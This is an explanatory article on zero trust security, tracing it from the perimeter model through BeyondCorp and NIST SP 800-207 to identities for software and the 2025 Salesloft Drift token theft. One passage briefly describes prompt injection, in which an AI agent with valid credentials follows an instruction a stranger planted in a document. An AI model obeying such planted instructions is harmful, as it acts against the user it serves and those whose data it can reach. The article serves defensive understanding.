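# Zero trust architecture for AI agents and the question of the system boundary

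## From the guarded network to zero trust, up to 2019

Zero trust architecture is an approach to computer security that grants no request for data or services merely because of where it comes from. Software checks who is asking, from what device and for what, and it applies the same checks in the office as on a hotel's Wi-Fi. The older method put the checks at the edge of a company's network and largely trusted whatever was inside. Security staff developed zero trust during the 2000s and 2010s, mostly for human employees and their laptops. Companies now want to use it for AI agents, which act for a user in systems that often belong to somebody else. This raises the question of where the system that somebody has to keep safe begins and ends, which rarely came up with office networks.

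### Who asks for what

A payroll clerk opens the company's salary file from her work laptop. Security engineers call the party that requests access the *subject*. It can be a person, a program or a device, but it is often a combination, such as the clerk, her browser and her laptop. The salary file is the *resource*, meaning the data, service or device that the subject requests access to. The clerk's password is a *credential*, a piece of evidence that she is who she claims to be, and so is a code from her phone.

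*Authentication* means establishing who or what the subject is, and *authorization* means deciding whether that subject may perform a given action on a given resource. Authenticated subjects often should not be authorized. For example, a warehouse worker with a valid password should not have access to the salary file, but a system that only authenticates will let him in. *Least privilege* is the rule of granting only the access that the task needs. The clerk has to enter hours worked, so she can edit hours but not the bank accounts into which wages are paid. Someone who steals her password therefore can't use it to change those accounts.

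An *AI agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it take actions through tools with limited human supervision. Suppose the clerk tells an agent to find last month's overtime mistakes and email the people affected. The model produces a request to open the timesheets, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the emails are sent. Each request by the agent to another program, such as to read a file or send a payment, is a *tool call*. An agent can be a subject in access control, which never required subjects to be human. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the guide from the US standards institute NIST, counts applications and other non-human entities among the subjects.

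### The castle and the stolen laptop

For decades, the perimeter model was the default. A firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to rules, stands between the company's internal network and the internet. Employees working elsewhere connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that puts their laptops on the internal network as if they were in the building. In *BeyondCorp*, an article about the design Google was adopting to replace its own perimeter, Ward and Beyer (2014) compare the perimeter model to a medieval castle with one guarded gate, where anyone who gets past the gate can reach everything inside. They grant that the model works well enough as long as all employees work only in the company's buildings.

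A hypothetical but ordinary theft shows the weakness. A thief steals a salesman's laptop on a train. The VPN password is saved on it, so the thief connects and gets an address on the internal network. A shared drive there is open to any internal address, and it contains an old setup script with an administrator's password. The thief uses that password to log in to a print server and finds a second password there, which gives access to the payroll database.

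The salesman never had access to payroll, and the firewall did not malfunction. It let one permitted connection through, and every later step took place behind it. *Lateral movement* is the security term for an intruder moving from one compromised machine or account to others. Rose and colleagues write that it has been one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, and they trace it to the broad access that users get once they are on the internal network.

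A company could tolerate weak security inside its network as long as it knew where the inside was. Cloud services and remote work made that unclear, because the salary file might sit on another company's server and staff laptops connected from home and hotel networks. Inside the firewall, contractors used machines that the company neither owned nor configured.

Jon Measham coined the word "de-perimeterisation" in a 2001 research paper to describe the removal of the boundary between an organization and the outside world. In 2003, David Lacey of the Royal Mail, Britain's postal service, brought together a loose circle of corporate security chiefs to discuss the problem, and in January 2004 they founded the Jericho Forum. Its members expected the boundary to disappear. They wanted companies to stop trusting traffic based on its location in the network and to protect systems and data directly,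 with encryption and with checks close to the data. Until December 2008, only companies that used security products, not vendors, could stand for election in the forum.

The US Defense Department arrived at a similar idea under the name "black core", a strategy that shifted the focus from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. It is hard to tell whether black core or the Jericho Forum came first. Rose and colleagues mention black core first but give no date for it. Zscaler's *Why tell the story of zero trust?*, a weak source because it is a security vendor's timeline, says black core was published in 2007 and struggled to gain adoption.

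### Kindervag's slogan

The lasting name for this approach, "zero trust", came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, although Stephen Marsh had already used the words in a 1994 doctoral thesis that treats trust mathematically. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates Kindervag's concept to 2009. The report that introduced it to the trade appeared in September 2010, and *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from the security professionals' association ISC2, treats that report as the generally accepted origin.

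Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, argues against a saying in his profession that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft in the middle. His main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus and had the passwords and subscription codes of its clients. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop so that his partners could download reports automatically. The downloads continued until 2002, although he had left the job in 2000. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, noticed the fraud after it reviewed its bills and heard from victims. The bureaus themselves never noticed. The US government estimated the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million.

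The Cummings case differs slightly from the M&M image because he had working credentials and, at least at first, a legitimate reason to hold them. Cancelling those credentials when he left might have stopped him, as might limiting what a help-desk worker could reach or having somebody read the logs. Checking passwords more often would not have stopped him, since his were valid.

Kindervag's three rules were that companies should secure access to every resource regardless of location, adopt least privilege and enforce it strictly, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. He rejected the industry's motto "trust but verify" because, in his experience, security staff "trust a lot but verify very little". He proposed that they verify and never trust instead.

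Kindervag argues that identity on a network is only a set of asserted attributes, which may be true or forged, and that nothing in a packet shows the sender's intentions. He was thinking of dishonest employees, but the same problem arises when an AI agent with valid credentials follows an instruction that a stranger has planted in a document it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

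The 2010 model still focused on networks, however. Its remedies were encrypted tunnels, access control and traffic inspection. The report that introduced them stated principles, and engineers still had to work out how a large company might run without any trusted network.

### BeyondCorp

Google's answer was a program called BeyondCorp. The project's web page, *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, says Google began it after Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion campaign that investigators blamed on attackers in China. Ward and Beyer's article in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, does not mention Aurora but gives compatible reasons, namely mobile staff, the variety of their devices and cloud services. It adds that Google's experience had shown trust in the internal network to be misplaced. Erin Risk (2021), in *Google BeyondCorp*, calls the program the first time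 a large enterprise had put modern zero trust concepts into practice at scale. She was writing on a vendor's blog, but no earlier case of that size is well known.

The design removes the privileged network. Access depends on the device and the user, and normally not on where they connect from. Google therefore had to keep an inventory of every device it owned. Only "managed" devices, which the company buys and maintains, can reach corporate applications. Each has its own digital certificate, a file that identifies it cryptographically and points to its record in the inventory, but the certificate alone doesn't grant access. A second database holds the users and their groups. It follows the personnel records, so a person's access changes when their job does.

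Ward and Beyer walk through one request. An engineer in an airport opens the application in which Google's programmers review each other's code. Its public address leads to the access proxy, a gateway on the open internet that stands in front of the company's applications. The laptop presents its certificate. The proxy doesn't yet recognize the engineer and redirects her to a sign-on page, where she enters a password and a second factor and receives a token. Now the proxy has both identities, the device's and the user's, and a component called the access control engine runs four checks:

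- the user belongs to the engineering group;
- the user has a sufficient trust level;
- the device is a managed device in good standing;
- the device has a sufficient trust level.

The engine runs the checks on every request and denies any request that fails one. The owner of an application can make the checks more specific, for instance by requiring less for reading a bug tracker entry than for editing it. An engineer inside a Google building goes through the same procedure, because the office network offers little beyond an internet connection.

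A device's trust level changes with its condition. In the version that *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes, every resource has a minimum trust tier, and software continually works out the highest tier each device may reach. A laptop that lacks some minor updates drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical security patch may be able to contact only the services that would repair it. A device that Google knows to be lost or stolen can lose all access.

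Zero trust therefore limits what the thief on the train can do. There is no internal network for the laptop to join, and the saved password is useless without the second factor. Even with both, the thief could reach only what the salesman could reach, and only until somebody reported the loss. But a thief who grabs the laptop while the salesman is logged in can still get through. The certificate and token are genuine, so the requests pass every check until the token expires or somebody reports the theft.

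This approach required a great deal of record-keeping. The inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day, and the sources identified devices in different ways. One stored a serial number, another the number of the hard drive, and a third the fingerprint of a certificate, and repair staff moved parts from one machine to another. Because access decisions depended on these records, Osborn and colleagues report, typing errors and swapped identifiers could lock people out of their work. They also report that as exceptions accumulated, it became harder to tell an employee why the system had refused a request.

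Google also moved slowly. Its first access policy copied the old rules based on network address. A simulator on employees' machines then recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked. A device qualified for actual blocking only once more than 99.99% of its traffic over 30 days would have passed, and it had to run for another 30 days with blocking on before it became a strong candidate for the move. Ward and Beyer claim "zero effect" on the productivity of the large groups that had moved by 2014, and Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* later declared the migration a success. Google was reporting on its own project, however, and Ward and Beyer give no figures for intrusions before and after. These reports are good evidence that a very large firm can work without a privileged network, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks that prevents.

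BeyondCorp also had the advantage of operating within a single company. Google employed the users, managed the devices, and ran the applications and the proxy in front of them, so it could supply any facts about them that the access control engine needed.

### No common definition

Other companies also wanted zero trust, though they may not all have meant the same thing by it. In January 2018, Forrester analyst Chase Cunningham said in Computerworld's *What is Zero Trust?* (2018) that 17 out of 20 of his calls were about zero trust. Forrester had launched the term, so his callers were not a random sample, but vendors had noticed the demand.

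For *Zero Trust Architecture*, the first public draft of the NIST guide, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2019) surveyed the market by inviting vendors to present their products. No vendor offered a complete zero trust solution. The industry had no common set of terms, which made it very difficult for a government agency to specify what it wanted to buy. Products exchanged data through proprietary interfaces that the controlling vendor could change, forcing other vendors to update their products. The draft concluded that the field was not mature enough for widespread adoption and that no one had yet developed ways to measure its success over the older approach. It also left open how one zero trust environment should interact with another.

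Someone planning a network in 2019 could therefore choose between an analyst's principles, a blueprint that suited Google, and whatever vendors meant by "zero trust" in their sales material. In response, the NIST draft of September 2019 offered a technology-neutral set of terms, definitions and logical components, without specific guidance on how to deploy them.

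## NIST SP 800-207 and the access decision, 2020

NIST published the final version of its zero trust guide in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. The guide is for people who plan security at civilian federal agencies, but companies can use it too. It centers on how software decides whether a subject gets access to a resource. Rose and colleagues name the components that take part in this decision, the information it uses and several ways it can go wrong.

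### The definition and the seven tenets

NIST SP 800-207 (Rose et al., 2020) defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty when an organization enforces "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that it treats as already compromised. The uncertainty can't be eliminated, because a password may have leaked or a laptop may carry undetected malware. A zero trust *architecture* is one organization's plan for applying those ideas, with its own components, workflows and access rules.

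They add seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. This includes cloud applications, sensors that send readings to a database and, if the organization so decides, employees' own phones.
2. The organization secures all communication to the same standard, wherever it comes from.
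3. The organization grants access to individual resources, for one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. Access depends on a policy that takes current conditions into account. These can include the user's account, the software and the state of the device, as well as the time of day or a departure from the user's habits.
5. The organization monitors the condition of all the devices and software it owns or works with, and it trusts none of them inherently.
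6. Authentication and authorization take place before access and can take place again during it.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

The definition and the third tenet don't quite match. The definition calls for a decision on each request, while the third tenet calls for one on each *session*, a connection between a subject and a resource that stays open across multiple requests. Under that tenet, Rose and colleagues write, the evaluation for a given transaction could have happened only "sometime recently", not necessarily right before the session starts.

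Suppose the payroll clerk signs in to the timesheet application at 9:00 and changes an entry at 11:30. Software that follows the definition makes a new access decision at 11:30, while software that follows the third tenet may rely on the decision from 9:00. Either way, her access to the timesheets does not automatically give her access to the salary file, because that is a different resource.

Under the sixth tenet of NIST SP 800-207, an organization can require fresh authentication after a set time, when the subject asks for a new resource or tries to modify one, or when software detects unusual activity. One company might set these triggers so tightly that nearly every request gets its own decision, while another checks at login and again eight hours later, and both could claim to follow the tenets. Google's BeyondCorp checked every request, so the strict version is possible.

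In a news item about its later guidance, NIST describes zero trust as assuming that no user or device can be trusted, regardless of location or "previous verification". This goes further than the third tenet, because a session that runs on a recent check relies on previous verification, even if only for a few minutes.

### One request, step by step

A *policy decision point* (PDP) decides whether to allow a request. A *policy enforcement point* (PEP) sits in the path of the request and enforces the decision. In BeyondCorp, the access control engine made the decision and the access proxy enforced it. NIST SP 800-207 splits the decision point into a *policy engine*, which makes and logs the decision, and a *policy administrator*, which acts on it by opening or closing the connection.

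NIST SP 800-207 gives the example of an employee, here the payroll clerk, who wants to open a human resources application from her company laptop. A small program on the laptop, called a "device agent" but unrelated to AI agents, handles its connections. A gateway sits directly in front of the application, which communicates only with the gateway. In this arrangement, the device agent and the gateway together form the enforcement point.

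The clerk clicks on the application. The device agent forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine compares the information it has about the clerk and her laptop with the application's requirements, and approves or refuses the request. If it approves, the policy administrator sends the device agent and the gateway the details they need to connect, such as a network address, a port number and a session key. The device agent and the gateway then connect and exchange encrypted data. The connection ends when the clerk finishes her work, or earlier if the policy administrator cuts it off, for instance because the session has timed out or she has failed to authenticate again.

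This traffic runs on two separate channels. The *control plane* carries the messages that components use to decide on access and set up connections. The *data plane* carries application data, in this case the clerk's personnel records. The separation can be physical or logical, but laptops and applications should have no direct access to the control plane. Only the enforcement points send and receive messages on both planes.

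The separation restricts an intruder who has taken over the clerk's laptop. He can send requests to the enforcement point, but he should have no route to the policy engine, where he might change the rules. He may not be able to find the payroll database by scanning the network, since the database accepts connections only after the policy administrator has arranged them. The separation also limits the information the policy engine has. The personnel records don't pass through it, so it receives information about what the clerk does during her session only if the enforcement points or the activity logs supply it.

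KuppingerCole, a firm of security analysts, objected that the split between engine and administrator adds no value and can create confusion. XACML, an existing standard for access rules, already had a decision point and an enforcement point, and NIST borrowed both terms from it. The objection seems fair for products, since SP 800-207 reports that some combine the engine and administrator in a single service. The split is still useful for describing failures, because a wrong decision and a wrongly opened connection are different faults.

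### The airport and the implicit trust zone

An enforcement point can act only on traffic that passes through it. The area behind it is an *implicit trust zone*, where no further checks take place. NIST SP 800-207 illustrates this with an airport. Passengers go through the security checkpoint once, then wait near the gates with airport employees and flight crews. Everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted, at least to the level the checkpoint established. If a passenger steals a knife from a restaurant kitchen after the checkpoint, its scanners can't detect the knife.

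In the perimeter model, the trust zone is the whole internal network, which is why the thief with the salesman's laptop could reach the payroll database. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to the resources, which makes the trust zone behind each checkpoint smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The size of the implicit trust zone depends on where an organization can put its gateways. Some old databases can't communicate with a gateway of their own, so an organization may put one gateway in front of an entire data center. Rose and colleagues call the resources behind a shared gateway an enclave. They concede that the gateway may not be able to protect each resource individually, and that subjects may see resources they have no right to use. If a print server and a payroll database were in the same enclave, an attacker who had broken into the print server could try a stolen password on the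 database without passing through another gateway.

Another arrangement replaces the software on the laptop with a web portal. This suits employees' own devices and staff from partner companies, because nobody has to install anything. However, the organization learns little about the device, and only while it is connected, so it could miss malware that a laptop picked up between connections.

Even a gateway in front of a single application leaves a zone behind it, the application itself. Once the clerk is in, the application has to keep her from opening records she shouldn't, unless the enforcement point can tell one record from another. SP 800-207 therefore calls for access rules that are as fine-grained as possible and that distinguish between reading, writing and deleting.

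### How the policy engine decides

The *trust algorithm* is the procedure the policy engine uses to grant or deny access. It starts with the request, including the software that made it. It then uses a database of subjects and their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the resource owners' requirements, and outside reports of new attacks.

An organization can combine this information in two ways. A *criteria-based* algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. BeyondCorp's four checks worked like this. A *score-based* algorithm gives each piece of information a value, adds up the weighted values to get a confidence level, and compares that level with a threshold. If the level is too low, the engine can refuse access or grant less than the subject asked for, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

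Rose and colleagues give no formula or sample weights, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. A company rates each request from 0 to 1 on four factors, multiplies each rating by the factor's weight and adds the results. The clerk may read working hours if the total exceeds 0.60 and may edit them if it exceeds 0.80.

| Factor (illustrative) | Weight | Office, 10 a.m. | Unknown place, 2 a.m. | Office, 10 a.m., critical patch missing |
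|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of sign-in | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Condition of laptop | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Office hours and known place | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Match with past behavior | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **0.97** | **0.73** | **0.70** |

The ordinary morning request scores 0.97, so the clerk can edit. The 2 a.m. request comes with her password, code and laptop, but from an unfamiliar place and at a time when she has rarely worked. It scores 0.73, so whoever made it can read the hours but not change them.

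The last column shows a drawback of scoring. The laptop lacks a critical security patch and gets zero for its condition, but the other ratings still add up to 0.70, which is enough for read access. A criteria-based algorithm with a rule about critical patches would have refused the request. But a similar rule about office hours would lock the clerk out even when she has a legitimate reason to work late.

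An algorithm can also be *singular*, judging each request on its own, or *contextual*, taking into account what the subject has done recently, which the engine then has to record. The invented algorithm is contextual because of its fourth factor. If the company dropped that factor and scaled up the other weights to total 1 again, the 2 a.m. request would score 0.84, and the person behind it could edit.

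NIST SP 800-207 gives an example of the difference between singular and contextual algorithms. An employee in an agency's human resources department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records in a working day, but one day the number suddenly passes 100. A singular algorithm may not flag this, because the employee has the right to open each record and every request looks like the ones before it. A contextual algorithm may send an alert, since somebody might be using the employee's account to copy the files.

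The alert doesn't block access, however. By the time it goes out, the employee has opened more than 100 records, and a person still has to find out why. She might be stealing data or preparing the annual pay review. Lowering the threshold to 35 will catch more thieves but also interrupt more pay reviews. Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning phase in which the engine refuses some legitimate requests, and they warn against asking people to authenticate again when their behavior is normal. They also cite research on "security fatigue", in which employees face so many security demands that their work suffers.

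### What continuous verification verifies

The usual slogan for zero trust is "never trust, always verify", which appears at the start of the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025). Security staff also speak of continuous verification. Neither phrase specifies what the software verifies or how often.

In *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's later guide to building such systems, Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) regard it as fundamental to authenticate the user, the device that makes the request and the machine that hosts the resource, and to reauthenticate all three periodically. Each time, the software also checks authorization again. They call it highly desirable, but not fundamental, to check the health of both machines as well. The organization's policy determines how often each check takes place, so "continuous" in practice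 means at intervals and whenever something triggers a check.

The software can verify that the human resources employee's password and code are right, that her laptop belongs to the agency and has its patches, and that the number of records is within the usual range, but not why she wants the records. She could copy 25 a day for an identity thief and have 100 after four days without ever exceeding that range. The software also can't verify who is at the keyboard between authentications. It can only infer a change of person from a change in behavior.

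NIST SP 800-207 says that a contextual algorithm can help even against an attacker who stays close to the normal pattern. It probably helps somewhat, since it forces the attacker to work slowly. But the document's examples all involve obvious departures from the pattern, such as the 100 records or an accountant who signs in to the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognizable location. A patient attacker who knows the pattern is harder to catch, and the document gives no example of an algorithm doing so. Kindervag's point about intentions still holds, and the trust algorithm adds only circumstantial evidence of them.

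### Limits that NIST states

Rose and colleagues are fairly open about the design's weaknesses. An attacker with valid credentials can still access whatever their owner is allowed to access. For example, an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and company laptop may still get into the employee database. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to choose victims based on what their accounts can do. Administrators' accounts are valuable, but a criminal who wants money may do equally well with the account of someone who can make payments.

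NIST SP 800-207 states that zero trust "prevents" a compromised account from moving laterally through the network. This is too strong, because the document also describes enclaves that can hold several resources behind one gateway. It is safer to say that an intruder has to get past more checkpoints and can do less with each account.

The components that make access decisions also become critical. A human administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can open a resource to the wrong people, deliberately or by mistake. An intruder who takes over the policy administrator can approve connections that the engine would have refused. Rose and colleagues propose monitoring these components closely, and logging and auditing every change to their configuration. They also note that when software manages security in place of a human administrator, an attacker might trick it into acting on his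 behalf.

Resources can't connect to each other without the policy administrator, so an organization may come to a halt if an attacker floods that component with traffic or a cloud provider accidentally takes it offline. Keeping copies in several places reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Attackers could already cut employees off from a VPN, but a VPN served mainly people outside the building, whereas everyone in a zero trust organization depends on the decision components.

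Monitoring is also limited because the organization may be unable to read much of the encrypted traffic on its network, leaving it to study only details such as the source and destination. The records it collects are attractive to attackers. For example, an intruder can use a list of access policies to see which accounts are most worth stealing.

The tenets cover work within an organization or with its partners, but not anonymous public or consumer-facing processes. A tax agency, for example, can't require everyone who reads its website to install the latest updates. It has somewhat more say over people who register, and can offer or require a second authentication factor. It can also look for signs of a possible automated attack, such as a sudden increase in requests from outdated browsers.

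NIST SP 800-207 describes a joint project in which one organization runs a database and employees of another need some of the data. The first organization could create a special account for each of these employees, but that quickly becomes hard to manage. SP 800-207 recommends a federated identity system, in which each organization's enforcement points can authenticate the other's staff. The two organizations have to agree on this beforehand, so it works for known partners but not for strangers.

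Most organizations will combine zero trust with the old perimeter indefinitely. An organization that already has a network can rarely build a zero trust one from scratch, so Rose and colleagues advise moving one business process at a time, starting with one whose failure would do little harm. Before that, the organization needs an inventory of its users, devices and workflows, because gaps in it can lock people out of their work, as errors in Google's records did. Rose and colleagues suggest running the new policy in a reporting-only mode first, in which the software grants most requests and staff compare the logs with the policy. Google's simulator served much the same purpose.

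Rose and colleagues regard it as an open question how attacks will change. When an organization has moved only some of its processes to zero trust, attackers may concentrate on the others and use them to gain a foothold in those that have moved. They may also put more effort into tricking people into giving up their second authentication factor.

### Adoption and results since 2020

The US government soon turned these ideas into policy. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), aimed to bring civilian agencies to "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity". According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, agencies had to meet specific goals by September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year. Early maturity was a modest target, and OMB expected the full move to take several years.

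NIST tested whether anyone could build the architecture from products on the market. Borchert and colleagues worked with 24 technology vendors to build 19 zero trust systems in a laboratory. The laboratory had four simulated companies, a branch office and a coffee shop from which remote employees could connect. The team started with basic identity products and gradually added cloud services and finer divisions of the network. It tested the defenses with software that imitates attackers.

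The builds show that zero trust is feasible with commercial products, but the products did not work together easily. In the first phase, the team used the companies' identity products as decision points and relied on the vendors' existing connections, but many products didn't connect in the way the design required. Two of the early builds authenticated the user and their laptop and checked the laptop's health, but did not authenticate the machine that hosted the resource or check its health. A later build, around a Zscaler product, calculated no trust scores because no participating vendor had a scoring product that would work with it.

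Another build combined products from Microsoft and Forescout. If Microsoft's device manager found that a laptop broke the rules, Forescout's software could retrieve that finding, but Forescout's tools could not send their own findings to the device manager. Microsoft's sign-in system therefore could not block a laptop for a problem that only Forescout's tools had found.

Most importantly, Borchert and colleagues report that real systems often have several policy decision points, although diagrams usually show one, and that these typically don't share information. One may have a record that a laptop is out of date, while another has a record that its user has been behaving suspiciously. In the invented score above, each would have only some of the ratings, so neither could calculate the total. The policies are scattered in the same way, which makes them hard to understand as a whole. These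 problems arose within single simulated companies, where one team could configure everything.

Government auditors have found uneven progress in putting zero trust into practice. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Zero Trust Architecture Implementation* (2023). Almost three years later, and about 18 months after the government-wide deadline, it published *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General saw progress on managing identities and detecting incidents, but wrote that full implementation still required sustained coordination and investment.

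The Defense Department has its own deadline of 2027 for adopting zero trust. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 24 of the department's business computing programs, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. Four had no plan for meeting the deadline. The other 20 did not have this problem, but having a plan is an early step.

Few measurements exist of zero trust's effect on breaches. Rose and colleagues had no metrics of success to offer in 2020, and a later GAO overview listed as an open policy question which performance goals and measures would help justify the investment. Auditors can more easily establish whether an agency has carried out its plans, but that does not show whether fewer attackers got in. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) examined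 whether the department had developed a zero trust strategy and principles, as the law required.

A fair comparison would also be difficult. An organization that adopts zero trust usually replaces old equipment and introduces second authentication factors around the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped. It also logs more and may discover intrusions it would previously have missed, so its breach count could rise even as its security improved. A better measure might be how many resources an intruder reached from the first account he took over, since the design is meant to limit lateral movement.

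## Identities for software, from service accounts to AI agents

A company's payroll program runs at two in the morning, after the payroll clerk has gone home. It reads the approved hours from the timesheet application, calculates the wages and sends a payment file to the bank. The timesheet application has to identify the program requesting the hours, but the program can't receive a login code on a phone as the clerk would. It needs a *non-human identity*, one that belongs to software rather than a person and has its own credentials and permissions.

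Vendors of tools for managing these identities also publish counts of how many a company has per employee. These are sellers' claims, and the counts depend heavily on whether they include every key and certificate or only accounts.

### Keys, tokens and certificates

A *service account* is an account that an administrator creates for a program, much like an employee's account. For example, a payroll program could use one to log in to the timesheet application with a password it keeps in a file. An *API key* is simpler. It is a long random string that a program sends with each request to a service. The service looks up the string to find out which customer is calling and what that customer's programs may do.

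OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account on another service without sharing the password. The application is called the *OAuth client*. Suppose a sales manager connects a scheduling app to her work calendar. She approves the connection once, and the calendar service issues the app an *access token*, which works for a limited time. The service often also issues a *refresh token*, which the app can use to get new access tokens without asking her again.

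A *workload certificate* identifies a running program, or workload. It contains a name and a public key, and an authority that both sides of a connection trust has signed it. The program keeps the matching private key secret and signs something new with it for each connection. The other side can check that signature without seeing the private key.

| Form | What possession proves | What a thief can do with a copy |
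|---|---|---|
| Service account with a stored password | The caller knows the password | Log in as the program until an administrator changes the password |
| API key | The caller has the string | Send requests from any machine, unless the service restricts addresses, until someone revokes the key |
| OAuth client with tokens | The caller has a token that the service issued to an approved application | Use an access token until it expires, and perhaps use a refresh token to get more until someone revokes it |
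| Workload certificate | The caller controls the matching private key | Nothing with the certificate alone, but with the private key, act as the program until the certificate expires |

With passwords, API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens, the program sends the secret itself, so anyone who finds a copy in a log file or code repository can use it. A private key never has to leave the machine, which makes it harder to steal. But it doesn't prove that the program using it is the one the administrator installed.

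### How SPIRE issues an identity

A program that needs a secret to log in has to get the secret from somewhere, and whoever hands it out must already know which program is asking. SPIFFE, a set of open specifications, gets around this by relying on evidence about where and how the program runs. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. A central server issues the identities, and a helper runs on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI. For the payroll program, the process would go like this:

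1. **Registration.** An administrator chooses a name for the program and lists the properties that a process must have to receive it, such as the operating system account it runs under or its file path.
2. **Attestation of the machine.** *Attestation* means giving another party evidence, which that party checks, of what code is running and where. If the company rents the machine from Amazon, the helper gets an identity document for it from Amazon and passes it to the server. The server asks Amazon to confirm the document, then issues the helper an identity of its own.
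3. **Signing.** The helper fetches the registrations that apply to its machine, and the server signs an identity document for each.
4. **Attestation of the process.** The payroll program asks the helper for its identity without presenting any password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties. If they match the registration, it hands over the document, usually a certificate.
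5. **Mutual authentication.** The payroll program connects to the timesheet application. Each presents its certificate, proves that it controls the private key and checks that a trusted authority signed the other's certificate.

The certificate is valid only for a short time, so a stolen private key soon becomes useless. But an intruder who controls the machine's operating system can give the helper false evidence. If the administrator registered only an account and a file path, a tampered program at the same path gets the same certificate.

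### Services that call each other

A companion to NIST's zero trust guide, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), covers this kind of identity. It deals with applications made up of many small services, often spread over several clouds. One click by the clerk can set off a series of calls between these services. In the paper's design, a small program called a sidecar proxy sits beside each service, intercepts its traffic and acts as its enforcement point. This shrinks the implicit trust zone to little more than the service itself.

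They recommend five safeguards while the application runs:

- encrypt every connection between services;
- authenticate the services to each other;
- check that the calling service may make this call;
- authenticate the user on whose behalf it calls;
- check that this user may act on this resource.

Suppose the clerk edits an entry, and the service that draws the web page calls the service that stores the hours. That call should succeed only if the web page service is allowed to call the hours service and the clerk is allowed to edit those hours. A thief would need the web page service's private key to pass the checks on the service and the clerk's token to pass the checks on the user. The rules can be narrow. One of Chandramouli and Butcher's examples lets one service read from a single path on another and do nothing else there.

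Chandramouli and Butcher also specify what services do on each request and what they do only once per session, which Rose and colleagues had left vague. Services authenticate each other when they open a connection, because Chandramouli and Butcher think that doing so on every request, though ideal, would slow applications down too much. The connection lasts no longer than the certificate, and can be as short as 15 to 30 minutes. Authorization still happens on every request. Logging the user in again at each step is also impractical, so the system exchanges her original credential for an internal token that every service can check.

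Two of their assumptions fit AI agents badly. They justify the checks on users by writing that "all application requests are triggered by user actions", which is already untrue of a scheduled payroll run. They also acknowledge that organizations often don't know which calls between their services are legitimate, and suggest writing rules from a record of the calls services make today. That works for services that make the same calls every day, but an AI agent chooses its calls anew for each task, so a record of last month's calls is a much weaker guide to what it should be allowed to do.

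Chandramouli and Butcher don't think identity is enough by itself, at least for now. They want the policy to use other facts too, including network location.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

A theft in August 2025 shows why those other facts matter. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

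Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the cause found by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary says the intruders used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but it doesn't say where they got those tokens.

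In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. The thieves counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and retrieved records. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which could have let them into further systems. Salesforce answered the queries because the tokens were valid and belonged to an approved application, not because of a flaw in its core platform.

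Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By September, The Hacker News reported, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The true number is probably between these figures, since a company with a Drift connection may have lost nothing, and one that lost data may not have announced it. Larsen and colleagues found that, besides getting into Salesforce, the thieves had used Drift tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

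The tokens worked without Drift's language model, so nobody had to trick it. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Salesforce connection. But Salesloft could not centrally cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so it advised those customers to revoke the keys with each provider.

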